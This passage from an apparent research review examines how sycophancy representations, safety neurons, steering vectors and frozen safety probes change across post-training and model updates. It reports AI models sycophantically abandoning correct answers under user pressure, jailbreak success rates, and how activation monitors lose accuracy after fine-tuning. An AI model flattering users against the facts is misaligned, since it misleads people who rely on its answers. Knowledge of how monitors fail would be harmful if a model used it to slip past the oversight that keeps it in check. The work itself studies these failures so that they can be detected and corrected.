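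| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3-3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttal | OLMo-3-7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu-3-8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3-3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo-3-7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu-3-8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
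| Advice | SmolLM3-3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo-3-7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu-3-8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Almost all of the rise in the advice scores came before preference training. In OLMo-3, agreement with opinions increased most at the final RLVR stage.

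The high rebuttal scores for base models are less informative than they look. Half of the rebuttals came before the question rather than after an answer, so the score combines the two behaviors that Yao and colleagues separated. In the follow-up test, base models also received a transcript ending in "Revised Answer:", which strongly prompts a changed answer.

Preference training had a much larger effect in a different test. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, challenged models on 1,000 factual questions they had answered correctly, using 11 forms of objection. OLMo-3-7B gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through RLVR.

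They traced most of the increase to 125,000 preference pairs in which Qwen3-32B had written the preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The larger model is 22.5 times as sycophantic on this test. Training on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while training on them with the preferred and rejected labels swapped produced 0.6%. The data had no obvious examples of sycophancy. Only 11 conversations in the whole preference set included a factual correction by the user, and the model didn't sycophantically agree in any of them. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't reduce sycophancy.

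The DPO loss could explain the increase in sycophancy, because it rewards whatever distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones. If one model writes all the preferred responses and another all the rejected ones, training pushes the student toward the first model's habits and away from the second's. Across 15 students trained with different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. SFT on the preferred responses increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

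The official Tülu-3 model became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. But when Blank and colleagues retrained it on pairs made with the two Qwen models, its sycophancy rate more than doubled. So the choice of models to write the responses mattered more than the use of DPO.

Yang and colleagues also examined the training data, using a sycophancy direction from each finished model. They averaged the model's activations over each training example and measured how far the result lay along that direction, with the average example set to zero. SFT and preference data had the same mean score in SmolLM3 (0.025). Preference data scored slightly higher in OLMo-3 (0.066 against 0.052) and lower in Tülu-3 (0.001 against 0.014). The models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, so the researchers conclude that SFT exposes them to much more sycophancy.

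This measure averages over all responses, so it can miss the effect of preference training, which depends on which responses are preferred. Swapping the labels in Blank and colleagues' data changed the outcome from 35% to 0.6%, but the average would have been the same because the text didn't change. The difference between preferred and rejected responses is more relevant, and Yang and colleagues found that preferred responses scored higher in all three models. Their OLMo-3 direction is also questionable, since adding it raised sycophancy by only 0.8 points, well within the error, although subtracting it lowered sycophancy by 11 points. The study is good evidence that SFT can produce much of a model's sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from preference training.

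### Directions for particular cues

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines these representations in base and instruct models from five families. The study used seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. For each cue, the researchers took questions that the model answered correctly without it, then subtracted the average activation when the model resisted the cue from the average when the cue changed its answer.

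In the instruct models, these directions predicted flips on question sets that weren't used to construct them, with each model's average AUROC falling between 0.69 and 0.82. Subtracting the directions during inference reversed 7–20% of the flips, while subtracting a random direction reversed under 5%.

Most base models flipped too rarely for this method, so the team borrowed the labels from each instruct model and tested whether the base model's activations could separate the same two groups of questions. Because any separation might reflect question difficulty, the team repeated the test without the cue. For suggested answers, the base models' AUROC was 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it. For five other cues, the average difference was only 0.03. The base and instruct directions were nearly unrelated in four families, with cosines of 0.04 to 0.10. Qwen2.5 was an exception, because its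 base model flipped more often than its instruct version.

In OLMo-2, the main change came at SFT, when the flip rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7%. The directions found after SFT had an average cosine of 0.83 with those of the final model. In this one lineage, a cue direction found after SFT would therefore be fairly close to the final model's, but one found in the base model would be a poor substitute for it.

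Directions for different cues were only sometimes similar. Four of them had pairwise cosines of 0.72 to 0.85 in Qwen2.5, but the cosines for the same four cues averaged 0.07 in Llama-3.1. The directions in Llama-3.1 were still more interchangeable than their low cosines suggest. Subtracting a cue's own direction reversed 29% of its flips, compared with 22% for another cue's direction and 0.8% for a random direction. Different directions may therefore act through the same later components.

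### Heads that carry the cue through training

An attention head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer. Researchers have linked sycophancy to particular heads since at least *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), which identified the 64 heads that most influenced the output. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) asked whether such heads exist before post-training. Their results qualify those of the earlier study of cue directions, which all three had also worked on.

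That study gave base models prompts in the instruct models' chat format. *Many Biases, One Circuit* found that four of six base models rarely answer correctly in this format, so they have few correct answers to abandon. When prompted in plain text, base models often followed cues. On matched questions, post-training significantly lowered the rate of cue-following in four of the six families and raised it in OLMo-2, from 33% to 43%.

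In three instruct models, a set of eight heads accounted for most of the effect. Resetting their outputs to the values they had without the cue reversed 69–92% of flips across four kinds of cue, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the instruct model barely changed its behavior, so the difference between the two versions doesn't lie in those weights.

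LoRA training on about 200 general assistant examples, none with a misleading cue, made the Llama-3.1-8B base model follow cues in chat format at least as often as Tülu-3's SFT checkpoint, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight heads previously found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed 54–73% of the flips in the newly tuned models, compared with at most 3% for random heads. The same heads, identified by position, therefore had the same causal role in separately trained descendants of one base model. They also mattered without any training. Eight ordinary chat turns in the prompt made the base model follow cues much more often, and resetting six heads reversed about half of the resulting flips.

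Cues affected the answer more strongly at the final RL checkpoint than at the DPO checkpoint in 12 of 13 comparisons across Tülu-3 and OLMo-2. To locate the change, the researchers ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in the six layers just below the heads that read the suggested letter. When the cue was a suggested answer, this moved its effect 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. RL thus seems to have changed the information reaching these heads more than the heads themselves.

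The evidence comes from multiple-choice answers, and the heads played only a modest role in free-form sycophancy. In Qwen2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads. No comparable study seems to follow a fixed list of sycophancy neurons through SFT, DPO and RL.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike et al., 2026) gives one reason to doubt that neurons are the best place to intervene. The study examined models that change a correct answer after the user objects. Probes on feed-forward layers in Gemma-3-4B detected this behavior with up to 97.3% accuracy, but steering along the probes' directions worked no better than steering along random ones. Steering selected attention heads lowered the rate of abandoned correct answers from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. The feed-forward probes covered whole layers, so a few individual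 neurons could still matter.

In this study's tables, "base" means a model without steering. The sample replies suggest that these were chat models, although Yao and colleagues cite the study as showing that base models give in about half the time. The study therefore can't show whether the heads had the same role before post-training.

Heads can also persist while sycophancy falls. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied heads that matter both for judging false statements and for responding to a user's false belief. Setting them to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but left factual accuracy almost unchanged, so they seem to help the model resist the user's false belief. Between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which share a base model but differ in post-training, sycophancy fell tenfold while such heads persisted. Pandey also used DPO to reduce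 sycophancy in two smaller models, by 93% and 46%. The AUROC of a transferred probe stayed within 0.05 of its earlier value, so the probe would be a poor measure of how much sycophancy had fallen.

The directions associated with these judgments may be less stable than the heads. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that post-training moved the direction for sycophantic lies away from the directions for other falsehoods. Probes trained on the other falsehoods performed near chance on sycophantic lies in chat models and somewhat better in base models, where their AUROC was still below 0.75.

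### Which questions a model gives in on

Two models can be equally sycophantic on average but give in on different questions. Hermes-3 and Meta's instruct model were trained from the same Llama-3.1-8B base. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3 but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model.

Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicts this pattern in the finished model. Some verdicts change easily even without pressure, so they first predicted the pattern from the earlier checkpoint's unpressured answers. They then added its responses to pressure and calculated how much of the remaining squared error this removed:

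$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{error with unpressured answers and pressure responses}}{\text{error with unpressured answers alone}}.$$

If adding the pressure responses reduces the error from 50 to 5, $I$ is 0.9. The table shows results for two finished versions of OLMo-3-7B, one for ordinary chat and one for extended reasoning. A sibling is a model that developers trained from the same base model using a different process.

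| Source of the prediction | Chat version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Best sibling | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Its own SFT checkpoint | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Its own DPO checkpoint | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The base model was already highly sycophantic on this test, but its answers did little to predict which questions would produce sycophancy after further training. The predictions were much better for versions trained by reinforcement learning alone, with scores of 0.33 to 0.94. This suggests that SFT causes most of the change in which questions produce sycophancy, although the training routes also differ in other ways. A linear readout of the base model's internal activations improved the predictions for the chat and reasoning versions by only 0.07.

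Of the fifth of questions most affected by pressure in Tülu-3-70B's DPO checkpoint, 90% were also in the final model's most affected fifth. The overlap was 50% when the questions were selected using a sibling model, and would be about 20% if they were selected at random. A developer testing a new release can therefore use the preceding checkpoint to choose which questions to retest, but a related model is a much weaker guide.

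### Inherited persona vectors and later cue directions

These findings seem to conflict with the persona vector work of Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who found a sycophancy vector early in pretraining. The two results could both be right if a model inherits a general direction for agreeableness and learns its responses to particular cues later.

| | Persona vector | Cue directions |
|---|---|---|
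| Groups compared | sycophantic responses and their opposite | cued questions on which the model flipped and those on which it resisted |
| Evidence in base models | usable vector after 0.2% of pretraining | weak, except for suggested answers |
| Link to the finished model | vector from the end of pretraining has about a third of the effect of the finished model's own | cosine of 0.04–0.10 in four of five families |

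The proposal that models learn sycophancy in post-training is partly right, but base models already respond to particular cues. They follow suggested answers in plain text and rank sources much as their post-trained versions do, and *Many Biases, One Circuit* traces responses to four kinds of cue to largely the same attention heads. Post-training mainly seems to extend these responses to chat and change their strength. Giving in to an objection that offers no argument fits the proposal better, at least in the models that Yao and colleagues tested.

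Much of the remaining conflict may come from how researchers construct the two kinds of direction. Suppose a cue adds 3 units along one direction on every question, and the questions on which the model flips have 1 extra unit along another. The flipped and unflipped questions both contain the cue, so subtracting their averages cancels the 3 units and leaves only the 1. A cue direction can therefore miss the general response to a cue and capture what makes some questions vulnerable. Huang and Cai found that this vulnerability pattern forms mostly in post-training, so a base model could follow cues through the same heads as the models trained from it without having their cue directions.

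Nobody seems to have tested whether the inherited persona vector plays any part in following cues. Researchers could remove the vector from OLMo-3's base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints, then measure how much a suggested answer shifts the model's answer and how the model responds to a bare objection. If removal reduced the shift at every stage but affected the response to objections only after SFT, that would support the view that post-training adapted an inherited mechanism to a new use.

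## Safety neurons and steering vectors reused on later versions

Changing a few neurons or adding a steering vector can make a model refuse more reliably or reason better, but the evidence is mixed on whether the benefit lasts when the model changes. Safety training confined to a small set of neurons largely wore off when researchers then fine-tuned the models on mathematics. A saved list of safety neurons has proved more useful, because developers can use it to choose which neurons to retrain. Steering vectors moved between related models keep anywhere from none to nearly all of their effect, and changing the prompt format can be enough to remove it.

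### Tuning only the safety neurons

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, use "neuron" more broadly than most of the studies above. They mean any single row or column of a weight matrix, in the attention layers as well as the feed-forward ones. To find safety neurons, they gave a model harmful requests and measured how much a layer's output changed without each neuron. Neuron $N$ matters for request $x$ if

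$$\lVert h_{\setminus N}(x) - h(x)\rVert \ge \epsilon,$$

where $h(x)$ is the layer's normal output, $h_{\setminus N}(x)$ is its output without the neuron and $\epsilon$ is a fixed threshold. A safety neuron is one that passes the threshold on every harmful request in the set.

These neurons affect refusal. Removing them from Llama2-7B-Chat, where they make up about 0.5% of all neurons, raised the average rate of harmful responses from 4.2% to 87.2%. Removing the same number of random neurons raised it only to 6.0%. General ability fell slightly in both cases.

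SN-Tune trains only the safety neurons, using 50 examples of a model refusing harmful requests. One pass through the examples takes a few minutes. The harm score below is the average success rate of direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

| Model | Harm score before | After SN-Tune |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, instruct | 65.5 | 2.0 |
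| Mistral-7B, instruct | 70.8 | 4.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama2-7B, base | 98.8 | 5.3 |
| Llama3-8B, base | 100.0 | 13.5 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 100.0 | 13.8 |

To test whether such gains last, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They expected later training to disturb safety neurons that the model also needs for ordinary text, so they ran the same search on Wikipedia articles to find the neurons used for such text, which they call foundation neurons. A second method, RSN-Tune, trains only the safety neurons that aren't also foundation neurons. The table shows harm scores after the math training, apparently for direct requests only, since the starting values match the earlier scores for those requests.

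| Treatment | Llama2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.0 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics only | 41.0 | 79.0 |
| SN-Tune, then mathematics | 38.0 | 72.0 |
| RSN-Tune, then mathematics | 26.0 | 41.0 |

SN-Tune had lowered Mistral's score on direct requests to zero, but the mathematics training then raised it above its original level. RSN-Tune preserved more of the safety gain, though Mistral still ended slightly worse than it began. The protection reduced the improvement in mathematics very little, with Mistral's score rising from 43.7 to about 62–63 under any of the treatments.

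Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining harm to a shortage of safety neurons that aren't also foundation neurons. That is plausible, but they don't report which neurons the mathematics training changed. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT usually changes most of a model's weights, so the weights of the neurons that RSN-Tune selects probably changed too. Comparing the weight changes in safety neurons that do and don't overlap with foundation neurons would test the explanation.

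### Freezing the safety weights

Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that freezing the safety-critical weights during further tuning did not by itself preserve safety.

Refusal weakened instead of moving to other components, so this result is not evidence of migration. As with the toxicity neurons, changes in earlier layers may have altered the input to the frozen weights, or later layers may have stopped responding to their output.

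Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, report the opposite result. Freezing about 7.5% of a model's components during fine-tuning let it learn new tasks and stay safe. They classify only 1.3–1.4% of units in two Llama chat models as exclusive to safety, so the frozen set must include many units that also have other functions. Freezing more of the model leaves fine-tuning fewer ways to bypass the safety mechanism. Li and Kim also froze whole units, whereas by their account the earlier study picked out individual weights, which would leave the rest of each neuron free to change. Either difference, or a difference in the fine-tuning data, could explain the conflict.

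The evidence that a behavior moves to other neurons is better when training interferes with the original ones. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) reports that when training masks a model's main refusal neurons, the model rebuilds refusal in others. A list of refusal neurons can therefore go out of date even if the refusal rate stays the same.

### Repeating the training from a saved list

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) repair any damage to safety after fine-tuning. They identify the safety neurons once, in a chat-tuned parent model, and reuse only the list and grouping of those neurons for every variant later trained from it. They run the repair training separately on each variant.

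To make the list, they train a linear probe in each layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, using each feed-forward neuron's highest activation over the prompt. They keep the neurons whose probe weights are more than three standard deviations above the layer's average. Neurons that respond to similar prompts then go into the same cluster and share one update:

$$W'_i = W_i + U_{c(i)},$$

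where $W_i$ is the vector of input weights of neuron $i$, $c(i)$ is its cluster and $U_{c(i)}$ is the update that the cluster learns. Suppose the layer's input has 4,000 coordinates and 60 safety neurons fall into three clusters. Training then has to learn 3 × 4,000 = 12,000 numbers, compared with 240,000 if every neuron had its own update. Afterward the developer adds the updates to the weights, so the model runs no slower than before.

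The training data pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless questions with helpful answers. The team tested the models on 1,000 jailbreak prompts and had another model judge whether each response was unsafe. Across ten parent models, NeST cut the jailbreaks' average success rate from 44.5% to 1.1% by training 0.4 million parameters. Full fine-tuning cut it to 1.0% but trained 7.6 billion parameters.

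The variants were ten models that developers had fine-tuned from these parents. Each figure is the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded.

| Parent | Variant's purpose | Parent | Variant | Variant after NeST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Russian | 40.5 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | medical consultation | 54.2 | 64.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | financial reasoning | 69.4 | 72.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | role play | 58.1 | 74.7 | 0.2 |
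| Phi-4-mini | reasoning and science in Chinese | 25.7 | 58.0 | 1.4 |
| Phi-4 | clinical medicine | 25.2 | 39.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2B | Japanese | 22.0 | 26.3 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 7B | Korean | 34.0 | 38.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | programming | 65.1 | 70.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | mathematics | 50.9 | 61.1 | 1.1 |
| Average | | 44.5 | 53.8 | 0.8 |

Fine-tuning had made nine of the ten variants easier to jailbreak, and the jailbreak success rate rose by an average of 9.3 points across all ten. NeST then lowered the rate by 53 points. Most of this improvement therefore comes from safety training that the parent models never had, rather than from recovering safety lost in fine-tuning.

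This is good evidence that the procedure works, but it doesn't establish that the neurons kept their role. New training might teach refusal through almost any set of neurons with enough influence on the output. LoRA, which doesn't select safety neurons, lowered the parents' average rate to 7.6%. With a different judge model, LoRA and NeST had nearly equal rates, at 4.4% and 3.9%. The team reports no comparison with training the same number of random neurons, which would show how much the selection contributes.

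They could also test persistence by selecting neurons again in each variant and counting how many return. This count would be informative because the selection is fairly stable. Repeating it on one parent model with a new random seed gave an average Jaccard overlap of 0.77, and changing the source of the harmful prompts gave 0.90. An overlap of 0.4 between parent and variant would therefore be a sign of real turnover. Selection was less stable for hallucination neurons in Gemma, where the corresponding figures were 0.45–0.69.

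NeST somewhat reduced general ability. The parents' average score fell from 61.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K, from 74.0% to 69.1% on ARC (science questions) and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU. These figures don't cover the variants' specialties, so a hospital would still have to check that a medical variant had kept its medical skills. The treated parents refused only 0.9% of 500 harmless questions, but those questions came from the same collection as the harmless training examples. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a harder test.

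In the same comparison, the first judge scored jailbreaks as successful 50.4% of the time after SN-Tune, more often than in the untreated models. By the second judge's scoring, the success rate fell from 17.0% to 11.2%. Zhao and colleagues had used older models, other jailbreaks and a keyword search to identify harmful responses, so both sets of results could be right. Still, the fall from 65.5 to 2.0 in Llama3-8B is a poor guide to how SN-Tune would affect a newer model.

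Behrouzi and colleagues trained new updates for every variant, so it's unknown whether the parent's updates would have worked on the variants without retraining. The neurons are in the same positions, so the parent's updates could be added to a variant's weights with almost no compute.

### Reasoning vectors moved between related models

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, moved trained steering vectors between models. They added a vector to the residual stream after each layer and trained only these vectors, using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3 to 42.9. Training all the weights raised it to 43.8.

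They then inserted one model's vectors, unchanged, into its relatives. To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated the share of the possible gain that the borrowed vectors delivered:

$$r = \frac{s_{\text{donor}} - s_0}{s_{\text{own}} - s_0},$$

where $s_0$ is the recipient's score without vectors, $s_{\text{own}}$ its score with vectors trained on it and $s_{\text{donor}}$ its score with the borrowed ones. Base Qwen2.5-7B scored 12.04 without vectors, 36.44 with its own and 30.0 with those from the Math version. The share is therefore (30.0 − 12.04)/(36.44 − 12.04) = 17.96/24.40, or 0.74. The score without vectors has an uncertainty of 5.85 points, which alone puts the share anywhere between 0.65 and 0.79.

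| Recipient | Vectors from base | Vectors from instruct | Vectors from Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | own | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 0.94 | own | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Math | 0.36 | 0.21 | own |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | own | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.55 | own | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Math | 0.32 | 0.05 | own |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | own | 0.28 | no such model |
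| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 0.74 | own | no such model |

Vectors from a base model kept 0.55 to 0.94 of the gain when applied to the instruct version, while vectors from the instruct version kept only 0.28 to 0.38 when applied to the base. Transfer from base to instruct is also more useful to developers, who would want to move vectors forward to a later version. Only about a third of the gain remained in the Math versions, whose weights Wang found to be unusually far from the base models'. Persona vectors also kept part of their effect when moved forward.

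The shares can mislead when the recipient model's own vectors add little. The 7B instruct model's own vectors raised its score by only about three points, from 35.82 to 38.89, so the share of 0.55 is a gain of 1.7 points and the share of −0.34 is a loss of about one point. In the 1.5B instruct model, by contrast, the share of 0.94 is a gain of almost ten points.

Prompt format matters more. For the Llama result in the table, Sinii and colleagues prompted the instruct model in the same plain-text format as the base model, and the base model's vectors raised its score from 3.33 to 17.03. In a format with chat markers, the same vectors barely changed the score, which was 11.81 without the vectors and 11.66 with them. The instruct model's own vectors raised it to 26.14 in that format. Since people normally use an instruct model with chat markers, this failure is better evidence about practical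 reuse than the 0.74.

When the team trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mostly made the model start its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt improved accuracy by 10–11 points, about three-quarters of that vector's gain. Vectors transferred to another model might likewise help mainly by changing how an answer opens. Comparing them with a fixed opening word in the recipient model would show how much of the gain comes from other effects.

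### Translating vectors with a linear map

Sinii and colleagues could insert vectors directly because the related models had the same depth and width. Models of different sizes have different coordinates, so a vector needs translating first. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran the same text through two models and fitted a map that predicts one model's activations from the other's:

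$$h_B \approx M h_A + b.$$

A steering vector $v$ is a difference between activations, so the constant $b$ cancels and the translated vector is $Mv$. They fitted a reverse map at the same time, with a penalty if applying both maps in turn did not return the original activation.

The tests used Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with vectors that make a model respond in another language. The translated vectors worked on average, but results varied by language. For some languages they did about as well as the recipient's own vectors, and for others they had almost no effect. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results. Successful transfer of one behavior is therefore weak evidence that another will transfer, even between the same two models.

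A probe needs a different translation. Suppose model B represents a property on twice the scale of model A, so that $h_B = 2h_A$. A push of 1 in A corresponds to a push of 2 in B, but a probe weight of 1 in A has to become 0.5 in B to give the same score. In general, a steering vector $v$ follows the map from A to B, while a probe $w$ uses the map from B to A:

$$v_B = M_{A\to B}\,v_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B\to A}^{\top}\,w_A.$$

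Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, used both rules to translate directions for truthfulness and sentiment among instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The translated probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's advantage over guessing. The translated steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases.

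The gap is less certain than that count suggests. The probes' AUROC was nearly perfect, and in that range a sizable loss of separation barely changes the score. On a scale without a ceiling, the probes kept 65–79% of their separation and beat the steering vectors in nine cases. By the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive. Transfer between unrelated models is also a harder test than transfer between successive versions of one model, so both probes and steering vectors might transfer better after an ordinary update.

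There is stronger evidence that probing and steering work best with different directions even within a single model. To see why, suppose true and false statements differ by 1 on each of two coordinates, but the variance is 1 on the first coordinate and 9 on the second. The best linear probe weights the coordinates by 1 and 1/9 to reduce the effect of the noise. It separates the statements with an AUROC of about 0.77, compared with about 0.67 for the difference in averages, (1, 1). But steering the model along the probe's direction hardly changes the second coordinate, which may affect later layers just as much as the first.

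Real models behaved similarly for truthfulness. When side effects on unrelated text were equal, the best probe direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in averages did. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the difference in averages. For both concepts, the best direction for probing still differed from the best direction for steering in all three models.

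### What to recheck on a new version

A saved list of neurons is the easiest of these to reuse, because the new training can compensate for some drift in what the neurons do. The developer still has to measure refusal after that training and after any later fine-tuning, even on a harmless subject like mathematics.

A steering vector has no such correction. Its effect needs testing in the prompt format that users will have, at more than one strength and against a random vector of the same length. The test should also check for damage to other abilities. If the vector was computed as a difference in averages, recomputing it is probably easier than showing that the old one still works, since Chen, Merullo and colleagues needed only 100 pairs of examples per language. Vectors trained by reinforcement learning are harder to replace, so it makes sense to try the old ones first. In either case,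 a probe that still detects the property in the new version is not evidence that steering still works there.

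## Frozen safety probes after quantization and fine-tuning

Compressing a model rarely harms a safety probe trained on it, but fine-tuning the model often does. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four safety-related properties and tested them after 12 kinds of update. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in almost half the tests. Retrained probes recovered nearly all the loss, so the signal had usually moved within the activations rather than disappeared. Other researchers have found much smaller losses, and part of the difference may come from which tokens the probes read.

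### The benchmark

Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The harmfulness probe detects harmful requests, the high-stakes probe detects situations with serious consequences, and the privacy probe detects personal information in text. The refusal probe separates unsafe requests from similar-sounding safe ones. Each dataset had at most 1,000 examples, with 30% held out for testing. The high-stakes examples were generated from templates.

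Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. Three were LoRA adapters, trained on general instructions, safe behavior or the removal of personal data. Another three were the same adapters merged permanently into the model's weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on top of a quantized model, here with safety data.

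Duan read the final token of each prompt at six layers and trained five probes per layer, each on a different sample of the training data. Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe is a cell. Three quantization formats weren't available for Gemma, which left 2,520 of the planned 2,880 cells. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. Duan defined a big drop as a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more, and an operational failure as an AUROC below 0.70 after the update.

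| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only (GPTQ and AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

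In both models, big drops were much rarer after quantization than after fine-tuning. Across cutoffs from 0.03 to 0.07, the rate of big drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Duan suggests that quantization preserves the activations because it is meant to keep the model's outputs the same, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

The fine-tuning results come from only four adapters in each of two models, so the evidence is narrower than the number of cells makes it look. Merging an adapter barely matters, since almost exactly the same cells had big drops with and without merging. When Duan retrained the safety adapter with other random seeds, the median change varied by up to 0.024, which is over half the typical loss from LoRA. QLoRA had the most big drops, but the training data could explain some of the difference, because the QLoRA average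 covers only safety data and the LoRA average covers three kinds of data.

### Why the privacy probes failed most often

The overall failure rate is 13.75%, but rates differ widely between monitors. No quantized model caused an operational failure, so each monitor's failure rate after fine-tuning follows from Duan's totals.

| Monitor | AUROC before | Median change, all updates | Big drops, all updates | Operational failures, fine-tuning only |
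|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 43% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 6% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 6% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

The privacy probes also started with the lowest AUROC, which makes a big drop more likely for the same loss of signal. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier for the hallucination classifiers,

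$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $d'$ is the distance between the two average scores, in standard deviations. Suppose an update removes 20% of this separation. A probe that starts at 0.993 falls to 0.975, while one that starts at 0.848 falls to 0.794. Only the second counts as a big drop.

On this scale, the median changes in the table are losses of about 31% of the separation for private data, 12% for harmfulness and high stakes, and 8% for refusal. The privacy probes are still the most fragile, but they lose about four times as much as the refusal probes, rather than seven times. Duan suggests two reasons for this. Personal details may lie along directions in which activations vary little, so training easily displaces them, and one of the adapters directly changed how the models handled such details.

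Some of the adapters were trained on refusal and safety, yet the refusal probes barely changed. Duan concludes that a monitor can still work after the behavior it tracks is retrained. However, these probes predict whether a request is unsafe, not whether the model will refuse it. Their examples come from XSTest, which pairs safe requests with similar unsafe ones, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. A model can change how it responds to these requests and still distinguish the safe ones from the unsafe ones.

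The refusal probes may not stay stable in other training runs either. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) also trained XSTest probes on 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models, then fine-tuned the models on refusal data. According to a summary in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), the AUROC of ordinary probes fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.10 across layers under LoRA.

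### Drift or erasure

A frozen probe can fail because the model no longer represents the property or because the signal has moved. The example below shows the second case, using two harmful prompts, A and B, and two harmless ones, C and D. In the old model, the first coordinate depends on harmfulness and the second on something unrelated, such as the prompt's length. The probe's score is the first coordinate.

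| Prompt | Old activation | Activation after a 30° rotation | Old probe's score | Score after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | (1, 3) | (−0.63, 3.10) | −0.63 | 1 |
| B (harmful) | (1, −3) | (2.37, −2.10) | 2.37 | 1 |
| C (harmless) | (−1, 3) | (−2.37, 2.10) | −2.37 | −1 |
| D (harmless) | (−1, −3) | (0.63, −3.10) | 0.63 | −1 |

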